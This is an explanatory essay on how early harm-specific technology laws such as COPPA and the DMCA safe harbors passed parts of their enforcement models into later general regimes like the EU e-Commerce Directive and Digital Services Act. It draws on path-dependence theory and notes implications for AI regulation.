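# How early harm-specific technology laws shaped later general regulation, and what this implies for AI

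## What it means for one law to become the template for another

When legislatures regulate a new technology, they often borrow provisions from an existing statute, such as a definition, an age limit, a deadline, or a complaints procedure. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts what websites may collect from children under 13. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost every kind of personal data. The GDPR lets children consent on their own to an online service's use of their data from age 16, and member states may lower that age as far as 13.

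COPPA is a harm-specific law, meaning a statute that deals with one kind of injury, one group of victims or one type of data. The GDPR is a general regime, which covers a whole sector, technology or class of conduct whatever the particular harm. The GDPR may have copied the number it shares with COPPA, or the match may be a coincidence, and it takes evidence to tell which. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because legislatures have again started with narrow harms, including sexual deepfakes, chatbots that talk to children and software that screens job applicants. If later laws on the most capable AI systems reuse provisions from these early laws, their drafting matters well beyond their subjects, but if later legislatures can simply replace them, they are a fairly low-risk way to learn.

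### The six parts of an enforcement model

The enforcement model is the feature most worth tracing from one law to the next. It has six parts, which together turn a prohibition or a duty into something an official can act on. The American rules on vehicle safety recalls show all six.

| Part | In US vehicle recalls |
|---|---|
| Whom the law binds | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment |
| What triggers the duty | The maker determines that a defect affects safety |
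| What the maker must do | Report the defect, notify owners, offer a free remedy |
| By when | Five working days for the report |
| Who enforces | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| With what penalty | Civil fines |

A legislature can copy some parts of a law without the others. It could apply the five-day deadline to some other product, but have a state attorney general enforce it and let injured buyers sue as well. Saying that one law copied another is therefore usually too coarse unless the claim specifies which of the six parts were copied. Each part also depends on an assumption about the product it regulates, and a legislature that copies the part makes the same assumption about the new product. The recall trigger works because a carmaker can usually recognize a defect once it appears, and the duty to repair works because the cars still exist and have registered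 owners.

### Three kinds of path dependence

Path dependence means that earlier choices, and the order in which they were made, shape later ones. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three kinds, which come from economics, biology and rational choice theory. The paper is about the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, but each kind has a counterpart in legislation.

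Increasing returns path dependence means each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds; after a second red it is three quarters. The mixture eventually settles at a proportion nobody can predict at the start, and early draws affect it more than later ones. Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. Suppose one state orders companies to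 report data leaks within 30 days. Companies build a system around that deadline and their lawyers learn the rule. A second state then finds 30 days the easiest deadline to pass into law, and a third expects the remaining states to adopt it too.

In evolutionary path dependence, bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability, and the new form grows out of what already exists. *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) recounts such a history for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Congress created the FTC in 1914 to fight business trusts and amended its statute in 1938 to add a power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". When commerce moved onto the internet in the late 1990s, the agency began applying that power to privacy. An antitrust body became the country's leading privacy regulator, although no one had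 set out to create one.

In sequencing path dependence, the order of decisions determines the result, even when nobody's preferences change. For example, a legislature might have three equal blocs and three options: a narrow law, a general law, or no law. The first bloc ranks them narrow, general, none. The second wants a general law and fears that a narrow one would exhaust support for it, so it ranks them general, none, narrow. The third dislikes regulation and ranks them none, narrow, general. In paired votes, narrow beats general, general beats none, and none beats narrow, each time by two blocs to one. If the legislature first chooses between the narrow and general laws and then puts the winner against no law, it ends up with no law. If it starts with general against none, it ends up with the narrow law, and if it starts with none against narrow, it ends up with the general one.

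### From precedent to statutes

Path dependence is easiest to see in courts. Under the doctrine of stare decisis, courts stand by earlier decisions, and a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it, so the process is path dependent by design, as Hathaway observes. Precedent also makes judges less attentive. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify the result, and so less occasion to notice that conditions have changed.

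A legislature isn't bound by its earlier statutes. It can repeal last year's law, and it owes the old text no deference when it writes a new one. If earlier statutes nonetheless shape later ones, something other than legal obligation must explain it. Pierson concedes that policies are easier to change than constitutions, yet most of them last. One reason he gives is that a politician who changes course faces the difficulties of switching now, while the benefits arrive after the next election, often for somebody else. Another is that drafters who expect their rivals to take power sometimes make a law hard to undo on purpose, even though this also limits their own ability to change it.

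Governments can still switch from one path to another. Pierson's own counterexample is Britain's move to metric units, where the state could order everyone to switch at once. He considers this a modest example, because switching was otherwise easy and the real difficulty was coordination. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell 2013) argues that a rule is harder to change the more deeply it is embedded in the legal system, meaning the more other parts of the law depend on it. An age limit that appears in only one act is easy to amend, but it becomes much harder to change once school rules, contracts and a regulator's guidance all refer to it. Repealing the original law also leaves every copy in other statutes, and in other countries, unchanged.

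### Who carries the parts

Drafters have the most obvious reasons to copy from earlier statutes. They work against deadlines, and language that has already survived committee, negotiation and perhaps a court challenge is safer than new language. But copying does not guarantee that the earliest version becomes the standard. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reports a study by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein of the American state statutes that created the limited liability company, a form of business. The states tended strongly toward uniform provisions, but the first form of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Related work by Kobayashi and Ribstein found more uniformity where uniformity was more useful. These findings are among the few pieces of direct evidence on how statutes converge, and they weigh against any simple account in which the first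 law becomes the template for later ones.

Companies also help carry parts of one law into the next. A firm that has paid for a complaints desk or an age check would rather use it to meet a new duty than build something else, and it can lobby for rules that let it do so. Pierson argues that "sunk costs," which economists say to ignore, is a misleading label here because the old investment keeps yielding benefits under the old rule, while a different rule would require new investment before it yielded any.

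Existing agencies attract new duties because they already have staff, investigative powers and a budget. The people who benefit from a law also organize around it. Copyright owners, parents' groups and vendors of compliance software all have reasons to defend a model that serves them and to ask for it elsewhere. Organized groups can last for decades. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or 0.5 percent for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades.

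Earlier laws can also shape later ones through habits of thought, though this influence is looser and harder to measure. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. She views the participants as drawing on accustomed ways of thinking about technology. She chose early hearings because the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people have the most choice when a technique first appears, and less as money and habit build up around it. Winner was writing about machines, but the compliance systems that companies build around statutes can be nearly as hard to change.

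### An agency and its own past cases

An organization can keep following an approach that no rule requires, as the FTC has done with privacy. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the agency has built its privacy policy from individual cases, using its powers over deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

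Solow-Niederman reviewed the 147 privacy and security actions that the FTC filed between March 2013 and March 2023. Of these, 86 (59 percent) rested on deception alone. Fifty alleged only that a company had falsely claimed to take part in an international privacy program. When the agency alleged unfairness, it usually relied on an outside standard, such as accepted security practice, or acted on a subject that other statutes already protected. Ten of the 15 actions that rested on unfairness alone involved financial, health or children's information, or intrusion into the home. In effect, the agency borrowed from harm-specific laws, including COPPA and the credit-reporting statute, to define what its general power covered.

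In the late 1970s the FTC tried to regulate the advertising of sugary cereals to children, an episode known as "KidVid", and Congress responded by cutting its authority and funding. That experience has made the agency wary of using its unfairness power ever since. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence*, the abstract of an essay on the FTC, argues that the agency's deception power, which it developed carefully case by case, may now be harder to change than its unfairness power, because politics held back the development of unfairness. Even when the FTC takes the bold step of ordering a company to destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data, it may still be doing so on the ground that the company broke a promise.

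The figures do not prove that past cases caused later ones. Deception cases are cheaper to bring and easier to win, so an agency short of money might have chosen them even without that history. Solow-Niederman herself warns that correlation is not causation. The agency also changed direction. In 2022 it sued Kochava, a data broker, on the theory that selling precise location data was itself unfair. A judge dismissed the first complaint in 2023 but let an amended version proceed in 2024. Khan, Levine and Nguyen's *After Notice and Choice* describes a broad move in those years from policing privacy notices to limiting what companies may do with data. It calls the result "durable", but the three led the agency at the time, so the description is partly advocacy. After the change of administration, VanDruff and Cahill's *FTC's “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop* (2026) reported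 that recent security cases still relied on unfairness even where nobody could put an exact figure on the injury. But the FTC had long felt safest using its unfairness power in security cases, so its continued use there is weak evidence that the wider change has lasted.

### Influence, path dependence and lock-in

The claim that an earlier law shaped a later one can mean influence, path dependence or lock-in, which are progressively stronger and easily confused. Influence means only that the earlier law gave later drafters an idea or some wording that they could have done without. Path dependence means that the earlier law also made some later choices more likely, for instance by making one option easier to adopt or by creating groups that defend it. Lock-in means that an earlier choice has become so difficult to abandon that it persists even though a better option is available. Evidence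 of influence is not evidence of lock-in, since a legislature may copy an earlier law's deadline simply because the deadline works.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis focus their criticism on the strongest claim, that early choices can trap people with a worse technology. In a model of Arthur's, people choose in turn between two technologies. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 20 once a hundred people use it. Technology B is worth 4 at first and 34 once a hundred people use it. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone ends up with 20 when they might have had 34. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the model leaves out what people do about such traps. The owner of B could pay early adopters to join, and adopters who expect many others to join would choose B from the start.

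They therefore sort claims of path dependence by degree. In the first degree, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time. Only the third degree counts as inefficiency, and it requires a better option that was both known and feasible. They are also suspicious of easy examples of lock-in, such as the standard claim that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's layout is faster. They found that Dvorak had supervised a Navy study often cited as evidence that his layout was superior.

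Applied to legislation, the objection means that a critic who says an old statute locked later laws into a bad enforcement model has to name a better model and show that legislators knew of it and could have passed it. Pointing to a law that aged badly because the technology changed in ways nobody foresaw does not meet this standard.

Pierson replies that explaining why societies took a certain course requires understanding regrettable paths as well as avoidable ones. He adds that the market's remedies hardly exist in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital against its future benefits. Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree, conceding that politicians are imperfect entrepreneurs and that law built on earlier law may not escape a bad path as reliably as markets do. Their objection is still useful for judging whether anyone is to blame for a bad path, but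 it is a much weaker basis for predicting that legislatures will correct themselves.

### What would show descent

All of this depends on evidence that the later law took the part from the earlier one. The best place to start is unusual wording that appears in both. Many statutes contain phrases like "reasonable steps", so two laws that share one may be unrelated. A long definition that recurs clause for clause is stronger evidence. A repeated mistake, such as a cross-reference that makes sense only in the original, is stronger still, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Numbers work in a similar way. Any drafter might choose thirty days, but an unusual threshold is more likely to have been copied.

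When the text of a law does not show whether it was modeled on an earlier one, statements by its drafters can settle the question. Committee reports, official explanatory notes and testimony sometimes name the model. These statements need some care, because a sponsor may cite a respected statute to reassure colleagues about a bill that takes little from it, or may not mention a source that would make the bill look bad. Timing can rule out borrowing, since the earlier text must have been public while drafters were still writing the later one, but it cannot prove it. If many years separate the two laws, the influence may have come through other laws in between.

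The hardest test to meet is that no other source is more likely. Two statutes may resemble each other because both copied a third, because a trade association gave both legislatures the same model bill, or because the problem has few sensible solutions. The limited liability company statutes are a reason to take the last possibility seriously, since states converged most where uniformity was beneficial. All four tests apply separately to each of the six parts, since a law can easily take its deadline from one earlier law and its penalties from another.

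## The DMCA safe harbors and European platform law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, includes rules for one narrow harm, internet users posting songs, films and pictures without permission. European law now applies versions of those rules to every kind of illegal content, and large companies use them for trademark complaints although no statute requires them to. Researchers have studied the American procedure long enough to give some idea of how well it worked.

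### The bargain of 1998

In the 1990s copyright owners feared that fast, cheap digital copying would lead to mass infringement, and internet companies feared that they would have to pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the DMCA's rules for online services as part of a compromise between the two groups.

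The companies worried about secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's infringement. The Copyright Act has no explicit rule on it, so courts had developed their own. A company could be liable for contributing to an infringement it knew about, or for profiting directly from one it had the right and ability to stop. Instead of proving actual losses, a copyright owner can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At that maximum, a site whose users had uploaded ten thousand songs could in theory owe $1.5 billion.

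Section 512 of the copyright statute gives companies a safe harbor from infringement claims if they meet certain conditions. It covers four activities: carrying data, caching it (keeping temporary copies to speed up access), hosting what users post, and linking to or indexing material elsewhere (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Companies do not have to monitor their services for infringement, so copyright owners have to find it themselves. In return, owners can get material removed without going to court.

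The safe harbor in Section 512 is voluntary. A company that ignores its conditions breaks no law and only loses a defense. The threat of liability comes from rules that courts developed, and the safe harbor is valuable only as long as that threat is real.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a site that hosts blogs. She writes to the agent whom the site has designated to receive complaints. Her notice needs six elements:

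- her signature, on paper or electronic
- the identity of the photograph
- the identity of the copy she wants removed, with enough detail for the site to find it
- her contact details
- a statement that she believes in good faith that neither the copyright owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she may act for the copyright owner

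The perjury clause covers only her authority to act, so she faces no penalty for an honest mistake about infringement. Her allegation must be specific, though, because the site has no duty to search for the picture, as the commentary on Digital Law Online explains.

The site must then remove the picture or block access to it "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in hours or days. The site does not have to decide whether the photographer is right, and it has good reason not to try, because it loses almost nothing by removing one picture but forfeits the safe harbor if it refuses a valid notice. Yet the blogger may have had permission, or the post may have been fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism.

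A blogger who objects can send a counter-notice. It identifies the removed picture, states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, gives the blogger's name, address and telephone number, and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site forwards it to the photographer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the site must then restore the picture after ten to fourteen business days, unless the photographer sues. Even when everything goes well, a lawful post is offline for at least two weeks.

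Despite that "must", a site can ignore the counter-notice with few legal consequences, as the legal scholars Eric Goldman and Sebastian Schwemer point out in *How the DMCA Anticipated the DSA's Due Process Obligations* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Restoring the picture on time protects the site from a claim by the blogger, but the blogger seldom has a claim because most terms of service already let a site remove what it likes.

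The site also needs to have and reasonably implement a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not define how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer.

If the photographer's notice was false, the blogger can sue her for knowing misrepresentation. This remedy has helped very few people. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that a sender is liable only if she actually believed her notice was wrong, and as Goldman and Schwemer observe, a user almost never has evidence of that belief before suing.

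### What the procedure produced

The best-known evidence on the procedure is now a decade old. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders, and had law students manually check samples of takedown requests from Lumen, a public archive. The main sample contained 1,826 requests from a six-month set of more than 108 million, most of them to remove results from Google's web search.

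In 4.2 percent of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million misdirected requests. In one example from WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), representatives of the singer Usher targeted a site offering "The Fall of the House of Usher". The headline figure, 28.4 percent, covers every request that raised some question about its validity, including inadequate identification of the work or the copy (about 15 percent) and possible fair use (7.3 percent).

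A second sample covered Google's image search, where small businesses and individuals send most of the notices. Seventy percent of the notices in this sample raised serious questions. But one person had sent more than half of the notices in the sample, and without hers the figure falls to 38 percent.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes the study because Google helped fund it, the researchers interviewed nobody whose material had been taken down, and the 28.4 percent figure combines clerical errors with abuse. The sample was also overwhelmingly notices to Google. The researchers had disclosed the funding, said that no funder saw the results before publication, and warned that their figures did not describe notices in general.

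The complaint about clerical slips is fair, so 4.2 percent is the safer figure for outright error. The criticism of the sample size is weaker, since a random sample of 1,826 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The main limitation is the reliance on Google, whose search service receives automated requests on a scale that few other companies see.

The interviews may matter more for later law than the error rates. Most of the services interviewed still received a modest number of notices and had people read them. A second group received so many machine-generated notices that it processed them by machine too. A third had gone beyond the statute, with filters that block uploads or direct removal rights for trusted copyright owners. Urban and colleagues suspected that companies in the second group tended to move into the third. The procedure gave copyright owners quick removals,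 and most of the services that still reviewed notices by hand said they removed material even when they doubted the claim. Counter-notices, the part of the procedure meant to protect users, went almost unused, and many services had never received one.

### From copyright to all illegal content

In 2000 the European Union adopted the e-Commerce Directive, which set the basic liability rules for online intermediaries in Europe for two decades. Goldman and Schwemer call the DMCA the "blueprint" for the directive's liability exemptions, but they offer no evidence for this. Germany's Teleservices Act, which came into force in August 1997, more than a year before Congress passed the DMCA, is another possible model. It made a provider responsible for other people's content on its service only if the provider knew of the content and had a technically feasible and reasonable way to block it. Like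 the later directive, the German act covered illegal content of every kind, whereas the DMCA's safe harbors covered only copyright infringement.

The directive's wording nevertheless suggests that it drew on the American law. Section 512 protects a host that has no actual knowledge of the infringement and is not aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", or that acts expeditiously to remove the material once it learns of the infringement. Article 14 of the directive sets out the same steps in the same order and largely in the same words, but refers to "illegal activity or information" instead of infringing activity. The German act had no separate test for apparent facts and did not require a host to act quickly. Article 14 also omits the German act's distinctive test of whether blocking was technically possible and reasonable. Both the DMCA and the directive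 treat caching as a separate category, whereas the German act counted brief automatic storage as a form of providing access.

The directive's drafters could have borrowed from the DMCA. President Clinton signed the DMCA in October 1998, after months of public debate on the bill, and the European Commission published its proposal for the directive that November. The directive's recitals name neither law, so they do not show whether the drafters borrowed. But two sets of drafters are unlikely to have arrived independently at such a long and specific sequence of conditions.

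The directive's breadth may have come from Germany, or from the EU's aim of writing one set of rules for the whole market in online services. The claim that the DMCA was the directive's blueprint is therefore well supported for the conditions of immunity but has little support for the directive's breadth.

Unlike the DMCA, the E-Commerce Directive prescribed no form of notice, counter-notice, deadline for restoration or repeat-infringer policy. A European host could lose its immunity once it knew of illegal material, but the directive did not specify what sort of complaint amounted to knowledge. The drafters were aware of the gap, and Article 21 required the Commission to consider whether Europe needed rules on "notice and take down" and on search tools, the one American safe harbor that the directive had left out.

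Outside Europe, the United States openly spread the DMCA safe harbors by writing provisions based on them into its trade agreements with Australia, Bahrain, Chile, Korea, Morocco and several other countries.

### Copying without a statute

The clearest evidence of copying through compliance systems comes from American trademark complaints, where no legislature was involved. Congress never gave platforms a DMCA-style safe harbor for trademark infringement, and Section 230, the 1996 law that shields them from most claims over users' posts, does not cover intellectual property claims. Since the 2010 federal appeals ruling in *Tiffany v. eBay*, a platform has in effect had to remove a listing once it knows that specific listing infringes a trademark. The ruling left almost everything else open, including what a complaint has to contain.

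Forty-five large platforms in social media, blogging and reviews, e-commerce and print-on-demand have had to devise their own trademark policies. These public policies widely adopt the DMCA's six notice elements but otherwise vary a good deal. Together they contain 39 different requests for information, and some platforms require a registered trademark even though the law also protects unregistered ones.

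Any sensible complaint form needs fields for a name and a link, so those matches are weak evidence by themselves. The full set of six is hard to explain without the DMCA, because it includes formal declarations that no trademark statute requires. Companies probably followed the DMCA because they could reuse the staff and web forms they already had for copyright complaints. Platforms in the same line of business also tend to resemble one another, which suggests that some copied their competitors instead of the statute.

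The later stages of the DMCA procedure spread less widely. Fewer than half of the forty-five publicly mention a counter-notice or a repeat-infringer rule for trademarks. Some may have such procedures without publicizing them, and small sites could work quite differently. Still, companies seem to have adopted the complaint form much more readily than the accused user's right of reply.

### Conditions become duties

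The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept the directive's conditions of immunity almost word for word. It also added the procedure that the directive lacked and made that procedure compulsory. Goldman and Schwemer note that many of the new provisions first appeared in a non-binding recommendation that the Commission issued in 2018. Any influence from the DMCA therefore passed through at least two European texts before reaching the DSA.

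| Part of the model | DMCA, section 512 (1998) | e-Commerce Directive (2000) | Digital Services Act (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Online services that want protection from copyright claims | Online intermediaries, for all illegal content | The same intermediaries, with extra duties for the largest |
| Trigger | A copyright owner's notice, or the service's own knowledge | The service's knowledge | The service's knowledge, or a notice from anyone |
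| What to do | Remove; handle counter-notices; terminate repeat infringers | Remove | Remove; give reasons; hear appeals; suspend repeat offenders |
| By when | "Expeditiously"; 10 to 14 business days to restore | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously"; notices "in a timely manner" |
| Who enforces | Copyright owners, in court | Injured parties, in national courts | National regulators and the Commission, as well as courts |
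| Penalty | Loss of immunity | Loss of immunity | Loss of immunity; fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover |

A notice under the DSA has four main elements: an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. This list clearly resembles the DMCA's, but it omits the signature and the threat of perjury. The two notices differ more in their legal effect. A valid DMCA notice calls for removal even if the service disagrees with it, while a DSA notice requires the service to make a decision. The DSA notice counts as giving the service knowledge of illegal content only if a careful provider could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

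Goldman and Schwemer compare four features of the DMCA and the DSA that protect users. The first is the right to an explanation and an appeal. The DMCA only encourages services to provide one, while the DSA requires hosts to explain each removal and platforms to run a complaints system with human review. The second is openness. The DMCA requires a service to publish its policy on repeat infringers, and the DSA requires it to publish all its moderation rules. The third is whose notices get special weight. Under the DMCA, anyone who claims to represent a copyright owner qualifies. Under the DSA, regulators choose "trusted flaggers" for their expertise and can withdraw the status from those who make too many mistakes. The fourth is protection against abusive notices. The DMCA leaves wronged users to sue the sender, while the DSA requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently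 send plainly unfounded ones.

The change from conditions for immunity to legal duties matters more than any of these details. A European service can be fined for not explaining its removals, even if every removal was correct, while an American service that never explains them has broken no rule. The United States imposed a similar duty for a single harm in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent.

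Goldman and Schwemer are unsure whether duties will produce better results. A business that has to pay for appeals will spend as little on them as it can, and some services may decide that hosting users' posts is no longer worth the cost. They also worry about official pressure, because a regulator who oversees the removal of political speech has opportunities for censorship that did not exist under a copyright statute.

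### How long illegal content stays up

The DSA requires platforms to report their removal decisions to a public database, which has produced better evidence on timing than the DMCA did. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records from January to December 2024 to measure the time from posting to removal. It included only cases in which the platform gave illegality as its reason.

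A survival curve, P(t) = e^(−t/τ), summarizes the delays on each platform. P(t) is the share of eventually removed items that are still online t days after posting, and τ is the expected delay before removal. After τ days, about 37 percent remain. The estimates of τ were 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. On Facebook, then, about half of these items were still up after three weeks. The true delays are probably longer, because the curve understates the number of items that stay up for a very long time.

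YouTube's figure mostly reflects copyright violations, which made up about 92 percent of its roughly 408,000 records and had an expected delay of 276 days. But most platforms reported a median time from notice to action of under 24 hours in 2024, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone has detected or reported the content.

Under notice-and-takedown, the clock starts with the complaint, so even a very strict deadline does not shorten the time a post is up before someone complains. The researchers also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When posts were removed within nine hours of posting, on average, the circulation of illegal content fell by 95 percent or more. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw it fell by only about 60 percent, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference to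 circulation.

The simulation assumes that illegal posts are exactly as appealing as legal ones, but nobody knows whether they are. In the database, platforms attribute more than 99 percent of removals to breaches of their own terms of service, so the cases they label illegal are a small and perhaps unrepresentative group. The data exclude the platform X because its records looked suspicious. The audit has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show whether the DSA made removal faster or slower.

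### What Europe added, and whether it was locked in

The DSA's other main innovation is to require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the systemic risks that their services create, including the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections and minors. They must also take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. Neither section 512 nor the e-Commerce Directive contains similar requirements. In principle, these duties apply before anyone complains, since a recommendation system that spreads illegal posts quickly is itself a risk that the company has to address.

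This is evidence against lock-in. The American-style immunity had been in place in the EU for 22 years and companies had built their systems around it, but legislators still added regulators, fines, appeals and risk assessments. They went further in copyright, where the EU's 2019 directive made large sharing platforms directly liable for users' uploads unless they make their best efforts to obtain licenses and to keep out works that owners have identified. The directive abandons a good part of the 1998 bargain, which Congress designed specifically for copyright.

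More evidence supports path dependence. The DSA builds on the old immunity instead of replacing it, and it retains the ban on general monitoring duties. It also keeps the vague deadline for removing illegal content, despite stricter national laws. Germany and Austria had required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, and France passed a similar law in 2020. As Truong and colleagues recount, France's Constitutional Council struck that law down because such short deadlines left no time for a judge to decide what was unlawful. The EU then went back to "expeditiously". Habit may have played a part, but concern for free expression explains the choice at least as well.

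The stricter standard of Liebowitz and Margolis would require a better model that was already available in 2000. Risk assessment by very large platforms does not qualify, because no such platforms existed then. A notice procedure with appeals comes close, because the DMCA already contained one and the directive's review clause shows that the drafters had thought about it. Leaving it out of the directive delayed it by 22 years, which is considerable but far from permanent.

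### Cox v. Sony and the value of the safe harbor

The U.S. Congress has left section 512 essentially unchanged since 1998. The pressure on service providers to meet its conditions changed on March 25, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to infringement. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but terminated only 32 for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A lower court had already ruled that Cox's repeat-infringer policy was too weak for the safe harbor, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

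All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven joined an opinion that narrows contributory liability to companies that induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that particular customers infringe is no longer enough. Sony objected that this would leave the safe harbor without a purpose. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability of its own.

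Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She seems to be right about companies that only provide internet access. They now face little risk of secondary liability whatever they do about repeat infringers, and Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would have no further effect.

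The ruling's effect on companies that host users' material is less clear. A writer on the Mass Law Blog argues that it removes the incentive behind the whole DMCA system, because a host can now ignore notices without contributory liability as long as it does not promote infringement. Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures. A host stores the infringing copies on its own servers, so it could be liable as a direct infringer, and the Court did not formally change vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit. Neither kind of liability requires intent, and the safe harbor protects against both. Access providers like Cox, by contrast, never had to follow the takedown procedure.

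Six days after the Cox decision, a federal judge in California let a photography company proceed with its suit against Twitter, now X, for allegedly ignoring takedown requests for 111 pictures. The judge reasoned that leaving the pictures up after a notice could make Twitter a direct infringer. In his blog post *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), Goldman doubts that this reasoning will survive an appeal and notes that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. Both are trial-court decisions. For now, a host that drops its takedown procedure is taking a real risk, though probably a smaller one than before.

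The ruling also affects companies that sell AI tools. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a case in which authors accuse the chipmaker NVIDIA of giving customers scripts to download a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared its general AI toolkit to Cox's internet service. In May 2026 the judge let the claim go ahead because the scripts themselves, as alleged, might have no lawful use.

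A European court could not weaken the DSA's procedure in the same way, because the DSA's duties and fines do not depend on whether a platform is liable for its users' conduct. Congress could follow that example. Its options, according to the Congressional Research Service, include writing a clearer rule on secondary liability into statute and making some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. So far members have shown more interest in site blocking. According to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*, bills introduced in both chambers would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Companies like Cox would have to comply whether or not they were liable themselves.

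## COPPA and the spread of age limits and parental consent

President Clinton signed COPPA in October 1998, a week before the DMCA. COPPA requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, whereas the DMCA's safe harbor is voluntary. Legislators in Europe and California later adapted both the age limit and the parental consent requirement.

### Why Congress chose 13

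In 1998 the FTC found that 89 percent of children's websites collected personal information from children and that only 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Ariel Fox Johnson recounts in *13 Going on 30* (2020) that some sites used games, prizes and cartoon characters to get children to reveal their addresses and even Social Security numbers. Legislators worried that strangers would use such details to reach children and that marketers would exploit them. Parents had traditionally guarded against both, but a child alone at a computer could now bypass that protection.

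Parental consent predates COPPA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021) traces it to a 1974 federal law on school records, which gave parents a say in how schools share information about their children. COPPA applied the same approach to websites.

Both the FTC and the bill's sponsors wanted to protect teenagers as well as younger children. The agency proposed requiring parental consent for children of 12 and under. For teenagers, it proposed a weaker rule under which companies would tell parents and let them object. The Senate bill, from Richard Bryan and John McCain, applied that weaker rule up to age 16. Civil liberties groups objected that a 15-year-old should not need a parent's approval to visit certain websites. Companies also opposed the teenage provisions, and some people involved thought that sites for teenagers would be hard to identify because teenagers used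 the same sites as adults. Congress dropped those provisions, so protection stopped at 13. Two decades later, Edward Markey, who co-wrote the House version, said of the age limit, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then."

COPPA's age limit of 13 came from advertising, where Congress and industry bodies had long treated children aged 12 and under as especially vulnerable to marketers. According to *Why 13?* (2021), an essay by the head of the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), the limit did not come from research on how adolescents' brains develop.

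### How the law works

COPPA covers two kinds of commercial websites, apps and other online services. The first kind is directed to children, which the FTC determines from features such as the service's subject, visual style, language, advertising and audience. The second kind is for the general public, but its operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13.

A company that makes a drawing app for eight-year-olds must notify their parents before it stores the children's names and email addresses. The notice must explain what the company collects and how it uses and shares the data. The company must then obtain verifiable parental consent, for example through a signed form, a card payment, a phone or video call, or a photograph that matches an identity document. It must make a reasonable effort to verify consent, but it does not have to be certain. The Future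 of Privacy Forum points out that the approved methods confirm that an adult has agreed, but not that the adult is the child's parent.

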